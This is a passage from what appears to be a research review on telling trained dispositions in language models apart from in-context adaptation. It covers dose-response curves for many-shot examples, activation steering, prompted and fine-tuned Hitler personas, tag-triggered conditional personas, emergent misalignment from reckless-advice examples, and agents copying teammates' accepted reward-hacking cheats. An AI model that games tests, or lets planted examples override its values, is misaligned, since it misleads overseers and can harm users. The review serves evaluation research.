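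The effect of delay is harder to carry over. In the model of human memory, a trace fades with each intervening trial. In a standard transformer, the stored representation of an early token stays the same however much text follows, and attention can still return to it. But attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens, so added text can draw attention away from the token that matters, especially if the text is similar. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) also describes the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make poorer use of information from the middle of a long context. If information simply decayed with delay, the beginning would be the hardest part to use.

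### How models lose track of long contexts

Models get worse as contexts grow, although the decline is much larger on some tasks than on others. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on contexts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered a model's overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 without its reasoning mode lost 60.5%. Some of this decline may come from missing text rather than poor use of the context, because the test cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model's window.

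The results for separate abilities matter more to an evaluator of values. One part of ATLAS tested in-context learning by giving models a large block of labeled examples and a new case to classify. GPT-5.2 scored 98 out of 100 over the full range of lengths. On a test of finding particular items among similar ones, its score fell from 88 to 47 when the range of lengths grew from 128,000 tokens to a million. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same difference between the two tests. A model given a very long prompt may therefore lose a specific fact but still pick up the general pattern of its context. Lengthening the prompt could completely fail to weaken the influence of a role or tone that runs through it.

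Long contexts can also change behavior in ways that look like a change of values. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, median accuracy was 10.4 percentage points lower, and most models more often made up answers about things that didn't appear in the documents. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 54% of cases, up from 42%. In the refund scenario from KnownLieBench, a model with a long context might deny a refund because it failed to retrieve the policy. An evaluator could mistake this for dishonesty that the prompt had previously suppressed.

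Tasks with many steps are especially vulnerable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that web agents' success rates fell from 40% to 50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history, even though the relevant information still fit in the context window. Early mistakes can compound in such tasks, so a final success rate doesn't show how much the original instructions influenced each step.

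### What an evaluator may borrow

An evaluator may reasonably use load to weaken the influence of context. Blocking attention weakened it in Russin and colleagues' networks, and competing information weakened it in Wang and Sun's tests of language models. The results also suggest that similar, conflicting material is a more promising load than length alone, but the evaluator has to check in each model that the load weakens the particular influence in question.

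The assumption that load leaves trained dispositions intact needs separate evidence in language models. Even in people, load changed how much the slow process learned. A language model with frozen weights doesn't have that problem, but its trained dispositions still act through the same network that processes the crowded context. A model that would normally refuse to lie has to recognize that a statement is false and that a customer will rely on it, and load may interfere with either step. If the disposition is conditional, the model may miss the cue that triggers it. The crowded prompt may also differ so much from the training data that neither the context nor the weights guide behavior in the usual way.

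Suppose a model tells the customer the truth in 90% of cases, a log odds of 2.20. If the honesty comes entirely from hints in the context, and the rate without them is 50%, a load that halves the influence of the hints would lower the log odds to 1.10 and the rate to 75%. If the honesty comes entirely from training and load doesn't affect it, the rate stays at 90%. But if load also halves the effect of training, the rate drops to 75% in that case too, and the test can't be used to distinguish the two sources.

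To rule this out, the evaluator has to apply the same load to a behavior that is known to come from training and has no support in the context. If that behavior holds steady while one known to come from the prompt weakens, the load separates short-term adaptation from lasting learning in this model, as a larger set of pictures was meant to do in people.

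## Measuring how much context it takes to change a behavior

To weaken the influence of context, an evaluator first needs to know how strong it is. The most direct approach is to measure how often a behavior occurs by default, then add examples for or against it a few at a time and record how the rate changes. The result resembles a dose-response curve in pharmacology, with the number of examples as the dose. Two models that behave equally well in an ordinary test can have very different curves, with one changing its behavior after five examples and the other only after fifty.

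### Running the measurement

To measure the default rate, the evaluator needs a prompt with no role, employer or hint about what answer is wanted. Some behaviors, such as lying about a refund, only make sense in a particular setting. For these, the evaluator can describe the setting in the plainest terms and keep that description fixed throughout. No single wording is fully neutral, since punctuation alone can change a model's answers, but averaging over several wordings reduces the problem.

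The evaluator then adds examples. For the refund test, each example could be a short, complete conversation in which an agent lies to a customer. Examples also make the prompt longer, so the evaluator should run a comparison with the same amount of irrelevant text. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a passage about a town library for this purpose in experiments on how models estimate a coin's bias.

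The first few examples usually have the largest effect, so the numbers of examples tested should start close together and then spread out. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tested every number of examples from 0 to 8 and then 16 larger numbers up to 128. For each number, it used 100 random sets of examples, each followed by a random test question. Drawing new sets shows how much the choice of examples affects the answer, which repeating one prompt 100 times would not.

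Each question asked whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that matched the trait being tested was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model that only became more likely to answer "Yes" would not appear to have acquired the trait.

A default rate near zero is hard to measure by sampling. If a model lies 0.1% of the time, a test of 100 samples has about a 90% chance of containing no lies, and an evaluator needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 10,000 samples and ten lies, the 95% margin of error on the log odds is still about ±0.6.

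Token probabilities avoid this problem. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so an evaluator can tell from a single run whether "Yes" has a probability of 2% or 0.1%. This works only for one-token answers, and only if the evaluator has access to the probabilities. The permitted answers should also account for a reasonable share of the total probability. Li and colleagues ignored results where that share was below 30%.

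Measuring how often a model lies in a long conversation still requires sampling. The evaluator can measure the rate at counts where lies are common enough to observe, then use a formula for the curve to extrapolate back to a count of zero.

### The log-odds model

Bigelow and colleagues derive such a formula by treating a model's behavior as a belief about which of two characters it is playing, one with the trait under test and one without. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the first character after some examples equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the examples are if they come from the first character. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

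log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio

The starting tendency, b, is the log odds before any examples. To find the likelihood ratio, the researchers assume that a character's log likelihood falls by a fixed amount with each example that doesn't fit it. If all N examples fit only the first character, the second character's log likelihood falls with each one, so the evidence for the first grows in proportion to N.

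Real models gain less from each additional example. Earlier work found that this decline follows a power law, so in the formula the nth example adds evidence in proportion to n^(−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. Summing over all N examples gives approximately γN^(1−α), where γ measures how strongly the examples affect the model. Every example counts equally if α is 0, but if α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. With α at 0.5 and γ at 1, the first example adds 1 to the log odds and the hundredth adds about 0.05.

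The formula's last term describes activation steering, which changes a model's behavior without changing its prompt or weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Researchers record them for answers that show a trait and for answers that don't, then subtract one average from the other. Adding a multiple, m, of this difference to the activations at one layer makes the trait more likely, and a negative m makes it less likely. If the model represents the trait as a direction among its activations, the push should change the log odds by a constant amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. The full model is:

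log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The push has this constant effect only if it stays in place while the model reads. Li and colleagues instead applied one briefly, at the end of a series of coin tosses. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new tosses removed most of its effect, while neutral text of the same length did not. In a newer model with 27 billion parameters, the effect lasted about as well as a belief formed from real tosses.

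### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using five traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They chose traits that models seldom show by default but adopt almost completely within 128 examples. For each model and trait, they fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths.

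In Llama, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities on held-out data averaged 0.98, and it was about the same in the other two models. Llama's correlation was 0.96 on a task whose examples taught the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, and 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. In each round, the researchers held out two or three neighboring steering strengths and predicted them from the rest, so the formula mostly interpolated between known curves. They did not use it to predict an untested trait, or a whole curve from its default rate.

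Other formulas may fit about as well. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared four formulas for the effect of added examples on seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The formulas' average errors were all about 16% to 17%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. An evaluator can therefore use the log-odds model to summarize a curve without assuming that language models follow Bayes' rule.

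Steering also has a limited range. Very strong steering brought the rate of trait-consistent answers back to about 50%, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini. Evaluators who can't change a model's activations can set m to zero and use the rest of the formula.

### The crossover point

The curve's most useful summary is the crossover point, N*, the number of examples at which the behavior becomes as likely as not. The log odds there are zero, so:

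N* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With no steering, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula reduces to N* = b². N* is then about 15 for a model that lies 2% of the time by default (b = −3.89) and about 48 for one that lies 0.1% of the time (b = −6.91).

| Default rate of lying | b | Rate after 4 examples | Rate after 16 examples | Rate after 64 examples | N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | 45% | 86% | 99.7% | 5 |
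| 2% | −3.89 | 13% | 53% | 98% | 15 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 0.7% | 5% | 75% | 48 |

Two models that lie in 2% and 0.1% of cases both look safe when tested without examples, but after 16 examples the first lies in more than half of cases and the second in 5%. A constant shift of +1 in the log odds of lying would lower the first model's N* from 15 to 8, and a shift of −1 would raise it to 24.

The derivation also predicts the effect of mixed evidence. Examples for and against the behavior cancel, but they all count toward the total, and a larger total reduces the effect of each example. With 12 examples of lying and 4 of honesty, the evidence is 16^(−0.5) × (12 − 4) = 2, the same as from four examples of lying alone. Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that agreed with one another, so an evaluator should test this prediction before relying on it.

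A high N* doesn't always mean a strong trained tendency, because N* also depends on the examples. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 raises the N* of the model with a 2% default from 15 to 61. Llama needed more examples to adopt narcissism than the other traits, and steering toward narcissism had less effect. The researchers suggest that the narcissism data may give a weaker signal of the trait.

The value of b is ambiguous too. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar formula for models that learn a graph's structure from context, and proposes that more complex hypotheses start with lower log odds. A behavior might therefore need many examples because it is hard to work out, even if training did nothing to discourage it.

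A control model helps with both problems. Suppose a model lies 10% of the time before safety training and 0.1% afterward, with the same γ and α. Then training has lowered b by 4.7 and raised N* from 5 to 48. The examples and the behavior are the same for both models, so they can't explain the difference in N*.

It also helps to report how far the examples move each model from its own starting point. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does this with a running total of changes in log odds that starts at zero. In that study, the model that responded most to evidence made the least accurate forecasts, so a large response does not necessarily indicate good judgment.

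### Whether training and context change the same belief

The log-odds model raises an objection to separating trained dispositions from in-context adaptation at all. If training and context both add to the same sum, they may be two ways of changing one belief about which character the language model is playing, and so differ only in degree.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the theory behind this objection. To predict text well, a model has to learn to imitate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it to write the part of one character, the Assistant, in conversations with users. In the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Characters who would have given the trained answer become more probable, and the rest less probable. Training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the context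 of each conversation makes some of them more likely. On this view, a prompt full of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests gets the model to comply because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

The theory explains some surprising effects of training. A model trained on insecure code that nobody asked for may express a wish to harm people, as a character who sabotages code might. This broader change doesn't appear if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, because writing it no longer suggests bad intentions.

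Researchers have also looked for the belief inside the model. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 statements by one of three characters. They described its activations as a mixture of three reference patterns, one for each character, with weights that add up to 1. The weight on the character who made the statements rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 after 128. A belief should respond to evidence this way, but the experiment varied only the context. The researchers also didn't alter these activations to test whether the model's behavior would change.

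Marks and colleagues review more direct evidence, including experiments in which training data, system prompts and examples all shifted a model's activations along the same directions, and pushing them along those directions changed the model's behavior. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction that tracks how far a model is in its default Assistant role. Steering toward the Assistant reinforced harmless behavior, and movement away from it predicted lapses into harmful or bizarre behavior. The same direction exists in models not yet trained as assistants, which suggests that this training uses a character the model could already represent.

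A single belief about character probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Marks and colleagues find it "somewhat too strong" to treat fine-tuning as only an update on evidence. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a task the model preferred and a harmful one. It gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across many versions of this test, the model before fine-tuning usually gave each result about 50%. Fine-tuning had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's part of the conversation, although the researchers don't think such results settle the question.

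Yan and colleagues also found that, in small networks, one part of the activations supported recognizing tasks from training and a separate part supported learning new tasks from context. Removing the first part erased at least 84% of what the context contributed on familiar tasks but no more than about 13% on new ones. Removing the second erased at least 85% on new tasks and no more than 4% on familiar ones. If large language models work the same way, choosing a known character is only one kind of in-context adaptation.

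The objection is probably right about many tests of values, because their prompts work by suggesting a character. But the distinction between in-context adaptation and trained dispositions still matters in practice, because only a tendency in the weights carries over to new conversations. If the difference is one of degree, a dose-response curve can measure it. For example, an evaluator can report that it takes 48 examples of lying to overcome a model's honesty, then compare that figure with how much such evidence the model is likely to encounter in use.

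### What else training can change

The comparison with a control model is simplest if training changes only b, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. Training made harmful behavior less probable at the start, but the model still adopted it after enough examples in the prompt. In small networks, light fine-tuning also changed mainly the starting probabilities, while heavier fine-tuning changed what the networks had learned about each task as well. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, changed what they had learned even further and made all four of the researchers' formulas fit less well.

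Training can also change how a model uses evidence. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a model that recommended flights based on a user's earlier choices. One copy had learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the other from the flights that users actually preferred. The first copy matched the ideal assistant's recommendation in 84% of cases, and the second in 69%. The copies differed in how accurately their activations represented the user's preferences and in how well they turned that information into a recommendation. In the log-odds model, differences like these could appear as changes in γ or α.

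An evaluator can check for such changes by fitting separate curves to the tested model and the control model. If only b has changed, the two curves stay the same distance apart on the log-odds scale for any number of examples. If the distance varies, a single difference in b misrepresents the effect of training, and the evaluator should report both curves.

The starting tendency may also lose some of its influence once evidence arrives. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, showed models a proposed answer to an arithmetic problem and measured how much weight they still gave their original preferences. A Bayesian reasoner would give its original log odds a weight of 1, but the models gave theirs only 0.20 to 0.65. A proposed answer differs from a list of examples, so the result may not apply to tests of values. If it did, a weight of 0.4 would cut the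 N* of the model with a 0.1% default from 48 to about 8. An evaluator should therefore not calculate N* from the default rate alone. Measurements at low counts would reveal the problem, because this model would lie about 15% of the time after one example, rather than 0.3%.

The form of the evidence can matter as much as its amount. Li and colleagues gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either one by one or as totals, then added new tosses to see how easily the models changed their estimates. An ideal observer would treat both forms as worth 64 tosses. The models treated the list as worth 20 to 53 tosses and the totals as worth 9 to 151, depending on the model and the question. When three of the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they treated both forms as worth 58 to 67 tosses. A curve measured with complete examples may therefore poorly predict the effect of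 a sentence that summarizes the same evidence. The evaluator should also use the same reasoning setting for every number of examples.

Most of the evidence for the log-odds model comes from yes-or-no questions and small models, while a refund conversation allows many outcomes between full honesty and an outright lie. Bigelow and colleagues also tested one larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. The log-odds model fit its behavior equally well, but Llama began to adopt the traits after only a few examples, so tests with few examples may be the most informative for large models. Some current models may not follow the curve if they recognize a list of bad examples as manipulation, as Claude Opus 5 may have done with the combined inducements in DecepEval. Bad behavior could then rise and later fall as examples are added, a pattern the log-odds model can't describe.

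## Evidence that context can override fine-tuned behavior

In most of the experiments behind the log-odds model, the prompt contained examples of the trait the researchers then measured. A model that reads 64 narcissistic statements and endorses another may only be continuing the list. The evidence that context can override training is stronger if the context changes behavior it never mentions. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, looked for such a change using only harmless facts about a person's life.

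### Harmless facts and a harmful persona

Berczi and colleagues put varying numbers of facts about Adolf Hitler into the context of Llama 3.3 70B. Each fact was a short question and answer about a topic such as his birthplace, favorite music or daily habits, and no single one identified him. They then asked the model ten questions, each in a separate conversation. Five asked for personal details, such as the model's name and year of birth, to see whether it had taken on Hitler's persona. The other five were unrelated to the facts. One asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, and another asked what it really thought about women and men.

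For each number of facts, the researchers asked every question 20 times, which gave 100 answers about identity and 100 on unrelated topics. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the unrelated answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

With about six facts, half of Llama's identity answers matched Hitler, and with 15 nearly all did. The rise followed the S-shaped curve of the log-odds model. Llama's alignment score fell from about 92 over the same range. The researchers don't reconcile their two figures for the lower score, which is about 53 in their summary but 20 to 30 after 32 facts in their detailed results. On a wider set of 38 questions, the score fell only from about 91 to 74, because the persona made little difference to many of the answers, especially those about AI and society. Results from the five original questions therefore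 exaggerate how much of the model's behavior changed.

Kim, Berczi and Ududec later extended the experiment to nine personas and thirteen models. The models took on a persona in half of their answers after 3 to 10 facts about it, and how misaligned they became depended on the persona.

### Counter-evidence against a fine-tuned persona

Llama's default assistant behavior came from training of unknown strength. To compare the effect of context with that of a known amount of training, Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts. They tested it after each of five passes through this data, with counter-evidence in the context. The counter-evidence was ordinary assistant answers, such as a reply that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses.

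After two passes, the model answered as Hitler 71% of the time by default, and counter-evidence recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, the default rate was 99% and counter-evidence recovered only 14%.

The two default rates correspond to log odds of 0.90 after two passes and 4.60 after five, so the persona ends up about five times as far from even odds.

The recovery figures measure how far a score for unrelated answers moved back toward normal, while the default rates count answers about identity. A recovery of 14% therefore can't be converted into the log odds that the counter-evidence contributed without the identity rate measured with the counter-evidence in place. The figure of 4.60 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.9 to 6.3 if the 99% comes from 100 answers, as in the experiments with prompts. More training clearly made the persona harder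 to reverse, but the data don't show by how much on a common scale.

In the models trained for one or two passes, four or eight assistant answers, meant as counter-examples, made the Hitler persona more likely. Berczi and colleagues think that the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and triggered the persona before the content of the answers could outweigh it. An evaluator who stopped at eight examples might conclude that the persona resists counter-evidence. Testing neutral questions and answers in the same format would show how much of the effect comes from the format.

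### Personas behind a tag

Another experiment tested whether an arbitrary cue could switch the persona on and off. The prompt contained equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, with a tag at the start and end of each Hitler fact. When the test question had the same tags, the model answered as Hitler almost every time. Without them, it stayed closer to a normal assistant. Moving the tags to the assistant answers reversed the pattern.

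The weights had not changed, so the model must have learned the rule from the prompt. Yet an evaluator who varied only the tags on the test question would see the behavior appear and disappear with a meaningless cue, as it would if the model had a conditional disposition.

In another experiment, Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned the model to associate the Hitler persona with the tags. By default, the model answered tagged questions as Hitler 60% of the time. Counter-evidence with the same tags lowered that rate to zero, but counter-evidence without tags raised it to 72%. The researchers suggest that the model keeps separate beliefs about its character for tagged and untagged text, and that untagged assistant answers sharpen the contrast between the two.

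The drop to zero is convincing, but the rise to 72% is less so. If each rate comes from 100 answers, a 12-percentage-point rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). The more secure finding is that counter-evidence weakened the persona only when it included the cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuned misalignment can also go undetected unless the prompt contains cues from the training data.

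### How much of this is role-play

A reader who tried to repeat the first experiment by putting 15 facts into a single message got a different result. Llama treated the facts as a description of someone else and offered neutral remarks about that person's likely views. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing. In their view, models recognize that the user wants them to adopt a persona and then work out which one, so prompted personas are "largely role-play". In their initial findings on prompted personas, some answers showed awareness of the imitation and others showed none. They added that early experiments suggested fine-tuned personas were deeper than prompted ones.

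This concession weakens the comparison between context and training. If the facts act as an implied request to play a part, it takes six of them to make the request clear, and Llama's trained values may not have changed at all. The counter-evidence might likewise act as a request to stop. The fall in recovery from 68% to 14% would then show that training made the model less responsive to such requests, which is useful to know but doesn't compare the strength of two bodies of evidence. Role-play is still a safety problem, because a user can act on harmful advice even if the model gave it in character.

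Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for changes in models' internal activations. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones. They then gave models the personas of historical figures and measured how the probes scored false claims that each figure would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an "aether", which Darwin presumably believed. A score of 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

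Prompting barely changed how Llama 3.3 70B represented these claims. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers also had little effect, raising the claims' scores by only 0.05. A more intensive method of character training raised them by 0.12. By comparison, Llama models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice scored false claims about historical atrocities 0.28 higher than before.

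The researchers also had each model assert false claims and then challenged it. The model with ordinary persona fine-tuning stood by 14% of its claims, compared with 62% for the model with intensive character training and 56% for the misaligned model. The probes may be detecting something other than belief, such as how plausible a statement sounds, but for ordinary fine-tuning the challenge results are consistent with the probe results.

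A persona can be shallow even when it comes from training. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues qualified their earlier concession. They found that on GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, a simple system prompt produced a persona at least as deep as their fine-tuned versions. Evaluators need evidence both on whether a persona is role-play and on whether it comes from the context or the weights, because these are separate questions.

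How bad behavior varies across prompts may help show whether it comes from training or prompting. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data and tested them on 822 varied prompts. The models' answers were more harmful when the original model's activations for a prompt were closer to its activations for the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between this distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Personas created by prompting showed no such trend. Bad behavior that fades with distance from a known training set is therefore a reason to suspect the training. The method requires access to the training data and the original model, and the reported correlations are from the layer of each model that gave the best result.

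### Broad misalignment from a few examples

Training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues later reported that narrow examples in a prompt could have the same effect. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates which features of the examples cause it.

Researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports and then asked it 64 questions, most of them about other things. In one version, the advice appeared as an assistant's replies to users, and the prompt ended where the next reply would go. In the other, the same advice appeared as document excerpts. They repeated this with ten sets of advice on each topic and then tested other models, in some cases using false beliefs instead of reckless advice.

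| Model | Content of the examples | Misaligned answers: shown as replies | Misaligned answers: shown as documents | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Financial advice | 30.6% | 0.6% | 640 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sports advice | 32.3% | 0.8% | 640 |
| Grok 4.1 | Financial advice | 10.9% | 0% | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Financial advice | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
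| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | Financial advice or false beliefs | 0% | 0% | 32 |

The misalignment reached unrelated topics. When the prompt presented the advice as replies, Gemini told a person who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home. Liu and colleagues removed every question connected with money, physical danger, health or crime. On the remaining 35, Gemini's misalignment rate after the financial replies was still 28.6%. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced an answer found slightly more misalignment than the judge model did. Each zero in the last row comes from only 32 answers, so the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

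Reading harmful text had almost no effect unless the prompt presented it as behavior to continue. For documents containing harmful financial advice, adding an explicit request to continue in the same manner raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 68%. The same request had no harmful effect when the documents contained safe advice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce this pattern. The model may simply have inferred that its job was to give reckless answers, which would make this in-context adaptation with no lasting change in values. The results also mean that an evaluator measuring a dose-response curve can get a steep or a flat curve from the same harmful text, depending on whether the text appears as replies or as documents.

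Adding more examples did not strengthen the effect. With financial advice, Gemini's rate was about 40% after two, four or eight examples, 27% after 16 and 8% after 64, while refusals became more common. This part of the study used only one set of examples, so their content or the length of the prompt could explain the decline. Still, the log-odds model predicts that the rate keeps rising. Earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues found that long runs of examples can weaken a model's trained refusals in other settings.

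### Cheating after seeing a teammate cheat

Researchers supplied the examples in these experiments, but in a team of AI agents, the examples can come from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty visible test that correct code would fail. The agents' instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to pass particular tests. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases.

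Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's last submission, labeled accepted or rejected. An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including cheats. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. The rise from 7% to 94% is a shift of 5.3 in log odds, slightly larger than the shift the order to deceive produced in MiniMax-M2.7.

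Seeing the cheat was not the only cause. The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and this sentence alone led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record did so. A later experiment varied just the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three | Shift in log odds from the first cheat |
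|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 1.9 |

One example of an accepted cheat had a large effect on all three models. GPT-5.6-luna cheated most often, but the example shifted GPT-4.1 further from its baseline. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6-terra, the next two examples together added less than 1 to the log odds of cheating, as expected if each additional example has a smaller effect.

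An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that the team permits cheating or by showing how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Permission clearly mattered, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But most agents still copied the cheat, so the demonstration probably helped as well. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

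The effect depended heavily on what remained in the context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. A trained disposition would have been present in the fresh agent too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Behavior that disappears with one agent's context can therefore persist in a group if its members keep reading one another's work.

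These experiments are weaker evidence that context can override training than the 94% figure suggests. Every prompt contained the rule against cheating, so lone agents may have cheated rarely because of that instruction. If so, the accepted cheat overrode another part of the context rather than a trained disposition. Testing lone agents without the rule would help, because a low cheating rate there would suggest that training was responsible.

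### What predicts which side wins

More training makes a behavior harder for context to reverse, as the decline in recovery from 68% to 14% illustrates. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that a broad change can take longer to form than a narrow skill. Models fine-tuned on insecure code could already perform the coding task at step 8 but were still aligned; after 40 steps, they were misaligned on unrelated questions. A developer could therefore save copies of a model during fine-tuning and give each one the same counter-evidence to see when the new behavior becomes hard to reverse.

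The amount of training alone doesn't predict whether context will override a behavior, though. Llama's training as an assistant was far more extensive than five passes through 90 facts, yet with six facts in the prompt, it stopped answering as the assistant in half of its identity answers. Assistant training teaches a model to follow the user's lead, including by taking on a role, so much of that training may have made the switch more likely. The outcome probably depends on how much the model has been trained to keep to a behavior when the context invites a different one.

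Evidence in the context changes a model's behavior more when it all points to one familiar character. Berczi and colleagues also tried prompts with up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or old names for birds, and none produced a noticeable change of persona. By contrast, Betley, Cocola and colleagues found in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* that fine-tuning on the bird names made a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century. For example, it described the electrical telegraph as a recent invention. Berczi and colleagues suggest that context can only move a model to a character it has already learned well, and that lists of cities or birds don't evoke one.

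Sturgeon and colleagues found results that support this explanation when they used the same method to give Llama 3.3 70B fifteen historical personas, five of them generic types such as a Victorian spiritualist. On average, the model adopted the persona in 10% of answers after 6 facts and 50% after 32. After 32 facts, the rate was 80% to 100% for the more famous figures and zero for some obscure ones. The threshold of six facts therefore applies to one of the best-known people in history. A test of values may be closer to that case than to the bird names, because roles such as a ruthless salesperson are also familiar. A few consistent details in a system prompt might be enough to suggest one.

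Models also differ widely in how strongly context affects them, but a model that resists one kind of context may not resist another. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler facts better than Llama did, with its alignment score falling only to between 70 and 80. The order reversed when Berczi and colleagues used material about the Terminator, who is a killer in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the sequel. Prompts set in 1984 led GPT-4.1 to give evil answers 44% of the time after one example and 70% to 79% after more, while Llama reached about 30% after 32 examples.

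The evidence on cheating is just as inconsistent. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Where the evidence appears in the context can affect one model more than another. Liu and colleagues asked Grok 4.1 to continue a pattern of reckless financial advice. It gave misaligned answers 35% of the time when the advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but 1% of the time when the same words came from a software tool. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 52% and 45%.

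## Varying set size, delay and load in a test of values

An evaluator could adapt the human set-size task to a language model by putting many rules in its context and measuring what it does as they lose their influence. No published study appears to have run the full test on a model's values, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately, mainly with word lists, formatting rules and arithmetic.

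The closest design is from *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026). They gave models lists that paired entities with tasks, then asked which task went with one entity. They varied the number of pairs and the amount of unrelated text before the question, which correspond to set size and delay. But they did not evaluate alignment, and a model that can recall a rule may still not act on it.

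### Writing the rules

Suppose a model answers customers on behalf of n shops, and the system prompt gives one rule for each shop. A customer asks whether a kettle is large enough for a family of four, and the product notes mention that its handle gets hot. By default, the model volunteers this drawback 90% of the time and otherwise answers only what the customer asked.

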